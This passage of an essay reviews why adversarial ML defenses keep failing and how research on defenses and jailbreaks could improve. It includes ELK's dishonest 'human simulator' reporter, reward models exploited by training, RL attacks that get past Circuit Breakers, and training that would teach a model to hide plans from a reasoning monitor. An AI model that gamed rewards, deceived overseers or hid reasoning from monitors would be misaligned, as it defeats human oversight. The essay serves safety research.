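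Control-flow checks let a program jump only to places its code could legitimately reach. Carlini and others showed in 2015 that attackers can sometimes do damage by chaining permitted jumps. The computer-use version of CaMeL has a similar weakness.

Engineers kept all three because they slow programs down only modestly and make attackers do more work. An attacker who once needed a single bug may now need two or three that work together. Rising prices for attacks also suggest that they have become harder. Zerodium, a company that bought attack software, offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely in 2015 and up to $2 million in 2019. That evidence is indirect, because demand also affects prices and phones gained many other protections in those years. The 2004 experiment directly measured only how long guessing takes.

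### What machine learning lacks

In his 2022 talk, Carlini said the cipher AES was "basically perfect" after less than six years of work, while his own field, machine learning, "can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads" after more than six. Defenses may be harder to build than ciphers, but cryptography and software security also had exact claims, rewards for attackers, a delay before people relied on a scheme, and protections that gave more security when combined.

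Most image defenses come with exact claims, but few language-model defenses do. Even the exact claims are modest by the standards of other fields. In another talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compared typical attack success rates, crediting the comparison to David Evans.

| Field | Claimed attack success | Broken if an attacker reaches |
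|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | $2^{-128}$ | $2^{-127}$ |
| Computer systems | $2^{-32}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Machine learning | $2^{-1}$ | $2^{0}$ |

In both the top and bottom rows, the attacker does only twice as well as the designer claimed was possible. The "broken" cipher would still be safe in practice, while the machine-learning defense goes from stopping half of attacks to stopping none.

Carlini concluded, "We are crypto pre-Shannon". In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy and proved that one kind of cipher achieves it. Before that, people mostly judged a cipher by whether anyone had broken it. The comparison fits language models well, because "harmful" still has no formal definition. It is less fair to image classifiers, since randomized smoothing comes with a proof. Carlini later named provable robustness on ImageNet as the result that had surprised him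 most.

A researcher who finds one flaw in one paper may get nothing for it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe someone who discovered that a new training method looked good only because its designers had tuned the older method badly. He posted this on Twitter but never wrote it up, saying that other researchers wouldn't value a paper about it. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" did win a best paper award at ICML in 2018, but it broke seven defenses at once.

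The NIST contest gave designers a reason to attack each other's schemes, because only a few could become standards. Bernstein helped break at least four of his rivals' submissions. Machine-learning conferences accept many defenses at a time, so a designer gains little by showing that someone else's fails.

Cryptographers also had time, since NIST called for post-quantum submissions in 2016 and didn't publish the first standards until 2024. They were right to wait, because someone can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them if the encryption is later broken. Cloaked images have the same weakness, but people started using Fawkes and Glaze as soon as they came out. An eight-year wait makes less sense for a chatbot's filter, since its developer can patch it and will probably replace the model within a year.

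Layers of defense work best together when breaking one doesn't help an attacker break the next. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested the SIKE key exchange on real web traffic alongside a conventional one, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both. The 2022 attack on SIKE didn't help break the conventional exchange. Two filters on a chatbot are less independent because they screen the same conversation. If each misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. An adaptive attacker will look for wording that fools both.

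### Would the proposed reforms help?

Releasing code is the easiest reform, and it helps attackers check a claim. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild most of the detectors they tested. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy strongly encourages it. The symposium also has a committee that tests whether the code for accepted papers works and reproduces the results, but it does this after acceptance and on a short schedule. A bad test can also be reproducible. For example, Sabre's robust accuracy disappeared only when Carlini changed a line of its test code. Companies also have a good reason to keep a filter private, because attackers could practice on a copy.

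If conferences required an adaptive attack, they would stop the weakest papers, but most of the defenses that failed in 2020 had already withstood an adaptive attack by their own designers. Reviewers can easily see that a paper has a section on adaptive attacks, but conferences are short of the expertise needed to judge whether the attack was any good.

An independent attacker would be a better check. An expert who spent two weeks on each of 75 submitted defenses would need 150 weeks, or about three years, per conference. Checking only the defenses that reviewers want to accept would be more realistic. At NeurIPS's overall acceptance rate of about 25%, that means roughly 18 defenses and 36 weeks. These checks would also delay publication, and someone would have to pay for them.

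A bounty that nobody wins costs its sponsor little beyond the work of judging entries, but an unclaimed prize is weak evidence of security. In June 2021, Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version of SIKE. The prize went unclaimed for 13 months, until Castryck and Decru won it with an attack whose published code solves the challenge in under five minutes. Bounties are also easier for companies to fund than for university researchers, who seldom have $50,000 to offer. The strongest attackers may be able to earn more elsewhere.

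Schaeffer and colleagues want machine-learning conferences to create a separate track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would check each critique, and the criticized authors could take part. Most large conferences currently can't attach a correction to a published paper or make its authors withdraw it. ICLR allows public comments during review, but few people read them later.

The main objection to a new track for critiques is that it would need more reviewers from the same overstretched pool. It could also fill up with attacks on easy targets. A short, checked correction attached to the original paper would warn people who might rely on the defense and would take much less work than a full paper. The track would be more useful for critiques that explain something new.

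The most ambitious proposal is to change what researchers study. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn and colleagues argue that experiments on language models combine too many uncertain steps. Researchers collect many kinds of harmful request, attack with an indirect goal, and ask another model to judge the answers. Schwinn and colleagues suggest studying one narrow behavior at a time, such as whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, since software can detect slurs much more reliably than "harm".

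They also propose training a model to hide a key and reveal it only in response to a secret trigger, then testing whether an attack can find an input that makes the model reveal the key. Because the trigger exists by design, an attack that finds nothing is too weak. Researchers can check attacks on image defenses in a similar way by removing the limit on changes to the image, but this doesn't work for language models, because even unlimited attacks often fail without a lot of human effort.

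Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to use open models and companies to keep fixed versions of their models available for research. They acknowledge serious objections. Real attackers face whole systems with filters and account monitoring, not a single model with a hidden key. People have beaten leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks missed and that a narrow test would probably have missed too. Models improve so quickly that a small, well-defined problem may be obsolete before anyone solves it.

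The history of image defenses is another reason for caution. Classifying small images under a fixed limit on pixel changes is about as simple and measurable as a security problem gets, yet researchers published dozens of false claims about it. The simple objective didn't prevent those claims, but it made them easy to disprove, which is an advantage over fields where experts can disagree about whether an attack worked.

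Schwinn and colleagues expected outsiders to break fewer defenses of language models than of image classifiers, because attacks on large models take so much time and computing. That hasn't happened so far. Two studies in 2025 alone broke all twenty defenses they tested. AI attackers may further reduce the effort required. The person who supervised the attack on HAWK, for example, was not an expert in that kind of cryptography.

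Checking what an AI attacker finds can take longer than the search. In the same project, Claude found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. But a program can check an adversarial example against an image defense in seconds, so conferences could run an automated attacker on every image defense before accepting it. They would have to treat a successful attack as grounds for rejection without treating a failed one as proof of robustness.

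## How can a researcher judge whether a defense is worth building and publishing?

Reviewers see a defense only after someone has spent months on it, so a researcher can save time by judging it earlier, when deciding what to work on. Researchers call skill at such decisions research taste. LessWrong's *Research Taste* defines it as the intuition that guides people "towards productive lines of inquiry". Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, describes it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. It develops slowly because testing an idea usually takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year to learn from. Olah suggests faster ways to get feedback, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or watching what happens when other people try an idea you had too.

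In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) calls taste the most important skill for doing research that matters. He starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, and tries to begin each with the part most likely to fail. For a defense, that part is nearly always surviving an adaptive attack.

Suppose one defense in five survives, building and attacking a rough version takes a month, and finishing the project takes another five months. A researcher who leaves the attack until last spends six months on each defense, or 30 months for each one that survives. Attacking the rough version first reduces that to ten months, with five spent on rough versions and five on finishing the survivor. This assumes that the rough version fails whenever the finished one would. Attacking early also weakens the incentive to test gently, because a researcher who breaks the defense loses one month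 of work instead of six.

Carlini also writes his best-case conclusion before doing the research, and drops the project if that conclusion would only restate the results. By this test, a designer who hopes at best to lower the attack success rate on a standard benchmark from 12% to 9% would probably have to drop the project.

A project's value also depends on its timing. Carlini considers himself probably the world's leading expert at breaking image defenses, and better at it than a decade ago, when it won him awards. He doesn't expect to win more for it, because nobody needs another such paper. One of the awards was for work that began in 2017, when Anish Athalye emailed him to ask him to try to break the defense in a paper Athalye was preparing for ICLR 2018. Carlini broke it, and the two noticed that the attack was general and used it on the other defenses at the conference.

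### Choosing a problem that someone can solve

Carlini gave a blunter version of this advice to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on telling a cat from guacamole, which any five-year-old can do. He urged his audience to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples.

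CaMeL fits this advice because it restricts what an agent can do without needing to recognize malicious instructions. The advice doesn't help with jailbreaks, since a chatbot that can provide dangerous information has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

The leaderboard figures support Carlini's pessimism about images. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 22 points from 2018 to 2020 but by only 8 from 2020 to 2024. Even 70% accuracy provides little security, because an attacker can try four times and will probably succeed at least once, as Carlini said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The Adversarial Mind*. If the attempts are independent, the chance is 76%.

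He was more worried about testing. He said he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but that nobody knew how to do this for a language model. That now looks too pessimistic about refuting bad claims, since doing so in 2025 often took only a few dozen queries. But a failed attack on a language-model defense is still weak evidence that the defense is sound.

### When is another attack worth a paper?

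Attacks can be as repetitive as defenses. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando (2025) complains that jailbreak research has become a contest for slightly higher attack success rates. He asks researchers to consider whether a project will reveal a new kind of vulnerability or just exploit a known one more effectively. Researchers already know that role-playing can get around a model's safeguards, so they learn nothing new from another fictional scenario. They also know that patches don't fix the underlying weakness, so the same is true of a small change to an old attack that gets past a patch.

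As evidence, Rando points out that people testing defenses still use GCG, an early gradient attack that adds a computer-generated string to a request, rather than its slightly improved successors. He contrasts this with research on memory errors in ordinary software. After the best-known early paper, researchers didn't write hundreds more about the same attack. In the important later work, they found different ways to exploit such errors or built protections such as stack canaries.

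Small gains may not even be real. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, suspect that most jailbreak developers substantially exaggerate how well their methods work. Chance can also produce an apparent gain. If two equally good attacks each succeed about half the time, and researchers test each on its own sample of 100 requests, the measured rates will typically differ by about 7 percentage points, so a reported gain of 5 points could easily be noise.

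Rando thinks an attack paper should either break something its designers claim is robust or explore a new threat model, such as agents or models that take in images and sound.

Some colleagues told Rando that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees but would prefer that newcomers learn on more promising problems. Students can also practice without publishing, for example by breaking defenses in the self-study course that supplied 24 of the defenses in AutoAdvExBench.

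Other colleagues replied that systems are getting more robust. Rando accepts this but attributes the gains mostly to closed commercial systems with many components, which are hard for outsiders to study. The time experts needed for one kind of jailbreak rose 40-fold, which supports his colleagues' view and matters to anyone trying to protect the public. The increase is less useful to a researcher who wants to know why models fail, because companies disclose only part of what they changed.

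The hardest reply to answer is "my jailbreak paper is the exception," because people are bad at judging the impact of their own work and nearly everyone will believe this about theirs. Rando suggests discussing a project with colleagues and outside reviewers while it is still an idea.

### How well do experts judge research ideas?

Rando's suggestion helps only if colleagues can recognize a good idea. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can do this and also measured how much human experts agree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one.

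When the researchers worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a judgment after the discussion, agreement with researchers outside that discussion rose to 68%.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and no other model clearly beat chance.

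The 77% agreement rate comes from fairly clear-cut cases, so it overstates how well experts agree about ordinary ideas. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worth doing, so the figure doesn't show whether the experts were right. The ten researchers came from two organizations in one research community and may share the same mistakes. Christian Szegedy, who helped write the paper with the panda, says in Olah's collection of advice that others first called most of his best work useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose dismissed ideas really were useless are seldom asked for advice.

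It takes too long to find out which papers last for that to guide a project. The committee that chose the best papers at ICLR (2026) called its process inherently subjective and looked to 2036 for evidence of which papers had lasted. In the meantime, the TASTE results suggest asking several people to judge the project and discuss where they disagree. In 17% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analyzed, someone had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and a quick experiment can sometimes settle those.

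### Proposals made to be broken

In one branch of alignment theory, researchers propose methods mainly to find out how those methods fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it would go wrong.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of complicated devices. The AI's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people approve plans whose forecast looks good. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so it still shows the diamond. The predictor must somehow account for the tampering to forecast that picture correctly. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that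 uses the information inside the predictor to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The builder first proposes training the reporter on simple scenes, where people know the right answer, hoping that it will stay honest in complicated ones. The breaker supplies a test case in which the predictor and the people each reason with their own Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The builder says that the reporter should learn to translate the predictor's variables into the human ones in that case. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. The breaker replies that the same training could instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe.

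Suppose people label 1,000 training scenes correctly. Both reporters then get all 1,000 answers right, so the training data doesn't favor the honest one, the direct translator. If people mislabel 10 of the scenes, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990, so training favors the human simulator. When a later plan makes the diamond falsely appear safe on camera, the human simulator answers that it is safe.

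The builder may argue that this story is implausible. If that fails, the builder needs a new method. In the next round, the builder has the person who operated the vault label the scenes, since that person knows what they did even when an observer would be fooled. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to reason like a very thorough human and still miss tampering based on physics that no human knows. The builder then brings in AI assistants to teach people the missing science, and the breaker answers that training may discover useful patterns far more easily than anyone can explain them. Finally, the builder has people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, and the breaker points out that this model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

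Researchers learned more from these breaks than from most breaks of image defenses because each one ruled out a whole family of methods and identified what the next proposal had to handle. Christiano and colleagues eventually narrowed the difficulty to one sub-problem, matching an AI's concepts to human ones. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the main contribution as many possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard. Each round also required only thought, and nobody had relied on any of the proposals. ARC found a counterexample to every strategy it had considered and later offered outsiders prizes for new proposals (*Prizes for ELK proposals*).

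The method can also lead researchers to reject good ideas. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. Many-step adversarial training would have failed it, because a breaker can easily imagine a network that resists a ten-step search but still has adversarial examples that the search misses. In practice, networks trained this way have held up fairly well for years.

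Designers of defenses can ask what else the network could learn that would pass the same test, which is the main question for people trying to break a defense. With defensive distillation, the network learned to produce larger logits. The designers would have had a good chance of finding this by asking why the gradients had become so small.

### An attacker that doesn't give up

The value of many partial defenses depends on human attackers running out of time or money. But some of the most worrying alignment failures have no human attacker. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains how a system's own training can act as the attacker instead.

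Developers often train a chatbot to get higher scores from a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like each answer. Training can raise the scores by improving the answers or by finding bad answers that the reward model overrates. These overrated answers are in effect adversarial examples, and the training process is the attack. FAR.AI reports that reward models for text give high scores even to gibberish unless developers keep the chatbot close to its original behavior.

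The swindler in the earlier cost model may give up after 10,000 failures or after losing an account. Most of what deters a swindler is absent in training, because there is no account to lose, the developer has already paid for the failed attempts, and every low score helps direct the next update.

One cost remains if the developer penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its original behavior. Training then aims for

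$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_0$ is the original, $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, KL measures how far the two chatbots' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose all ordinary answers get the same score, and a bad kind of answer starts with a small probability $q$ and scores higher by $\Delta$. After training, the odds of a bad answer are about $q\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so bad answers take over when

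$$\Delta>\beta\ln(1/q).$$

If bad answers start at one in a million, with $\Delta=5$ and $\beta=0.25$, the trained chatbot gives them more than 99% of the time. If the developer makes them a thousand times rarer at the start, someone searching for one by trial and error would need a thousand times as many attempts, which might be a very good defense. But the trained chatbot would still give a bad answer about a third of the time. Rarity protects much less against training than against people because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. Raising $\beta$ to 1 works better. Starting from one in a million, bad answers then appear only about once in 6,700 answers, but the larger penalty also limits how much the chatbot can improve.

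Real training may never reach this ideal solution. If a bad answer has a probability of one in a million and training draws 100,000 answers, the chance of drawing it even once is only about 10%. But limited sampling protects little if slightly bad answers also score slightly higher, because training can then reach the very bad ones in small steps.

FAR.AI's strongest evidence comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an attacking program against KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. A later attacker still won 76% of its games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

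Go programs are not reward models, but newer evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In the 2025 attack on twelve defenses, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to get past Circuit Breakers succeeded every time. The researchers deliberately rewarded the model for getting past the defense, whereas a developer would reward a chatbot for doing so by accident. In both cases, training raises a score that a fixed and imperfect network helps determine.

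The argument that a defense helps by making attacks harder therefore applies poorly to any network whose scores a system is trained to raise. It applies better to a check that the developer runs once, after training, because the system can't learn from the result. But companies won't readily discard an expensive model because of one failed check. If a check wrongly passes a bad model 5% of the time, a developer who keeps adjusting the model and retesting it has a 64% chance of a wrong pass within 20 attempts, even if the adjustments change nothing important.

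FAR.AI recommends designing training so that an exploit does less damage. For example, the developer can patch the reward model whenever someone finds an exploit, return the chatbot to an earlier version, and continue training from there. The reward model then only has to prevent the same exploit from working repeatedly.

Developers can also use several different checks, so that a system that evades one may still trigger another. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, has since warned that probes that read a model's internal activations need little compute but can make its defenses less independent, because they all depend on the same activations. Gleave's first choice of safeguard is to monitor the model's written reasoning, since jailbroken models usually still write down the harmful action they are about to take. If a developer also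 trained the model to pass that monitor, training would reward reasoning that hides the plan.

FAR.AI admits that the evidence is inconclusive and that not every exploit matters. For example, a self-driving car's reward model might overrate circling the block when road signs have certain stickers on them. This would annoy passengers but not injure anyone, as long as crashes reliably score much worse.

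### Five questions before publishing

The history of broken defenses and the advice above suggest five questions to ask before publishing a new defense. The table gives the answers for three defenses, using only what people could have known when each came out.

| Question | Defensive distillation (2015) | Glaze (2023) | Constitutional Classifiers (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim narrow enough to refute? | Yes, anyone could attack the same networks | Mostly, but people have to judge whether a style matches | Yes, one technique that answers all the test questions would do it |
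| Would a break teach something new? | Yes, few people understood gradient masking | Little, since the failure of Fawkes had shown the main weakness | Yes, few people had seriously attacked such a system |
| Can the designer patch it? | Yes, by training a new network | Not for pictures already online | Yes, within days or weeks |
| Who will rely on it? | Mainly other researchers | Artists whose income depends on their style | The developer, and a public that has no say |
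| Has anyone seriously tried to break it? | No, the designers replayed an existing attack | Not hard enough | Yes, for thousands of hours |

The questions affect each other, so a researcher can't judge a defense by counting the good answers. How hard someone must try to break a defense when testing it depends on who will rely on it and whether anyone can patch it. Distillation was weakly tested, but few people outside research stood to lose much when it failed. Breaking it also exposed a problem that affected many later defenses. It was worth publishing in 2015, though its designers should have claimed only that it stopped the attacks they had tried. A similar paper with the same evidence would not be worth publishing now.

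Glaze needed a much harder test than distillation because it can't be patched. Its designers' test missed a weakness that a slightly different training program exposed. Glaze could still help artists who needed to protect new work for a limited time, and its designers warned that the protection wasn't permanent. It was worth building for that purpose, provided that artists were told about the time limit as clearly as the success rate.

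Constitutional Classifiers do best, but a patch that takes days or weeks may come too late for the most dangerous information. The public challenge in February 2025 is the best evidence of a serious attempt to break them, since the earlier testing was on an unusable prototype.

It is fair to judge a defense only by what its designers could have known when they published it. Defensive distillation could not have been tested against attacks invented in 2016, but its designers had measured the shrunken gradients themselves, and researchers already knew that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. They could have quickly tried some of those examples on the distilled network. Glaze's designers couldn't have tested it against LightShed, which came out in 2025, but the study explaining why altered photos can't stay protected was two years old when they published. Later successes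 don't count in a defense's favor either. The second version of Constitutional Classifiers is cheaper and probably stronger, but that doesn't show that publishing the first was a good decision, since nobody knew then that the second would follow.

Weak defenses that led to progress should also do well on these questions. Adversarial training with a one-step attack, from 2014, passes easily. Its designers reported an error rate that anyone could check, few people relied on the defense, and its failure against stronger attacks pointed researchers toward the many-step version that still works. Most of the thirteen image defenses that failed in 2020 would also do well on several questions. Their claims were exact, they were easy to replace, and many of their designers had tried an adaptive attack. They do worse on whether a break would teach anything new, because by then researchers knew the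 usual causes of failure.

However, the outcomes of all these examples are already known, and it is easy to write questions that fit known outcomes. A conference could test the questions by having reviewers record their answers for every submitted defense before anyone outside has attacked it. With 50 to 100 submissions each time, a few years would be enough to learn whether the answers predict which defenses survive and, when a defense is broken, whether other researchers find the break useful.
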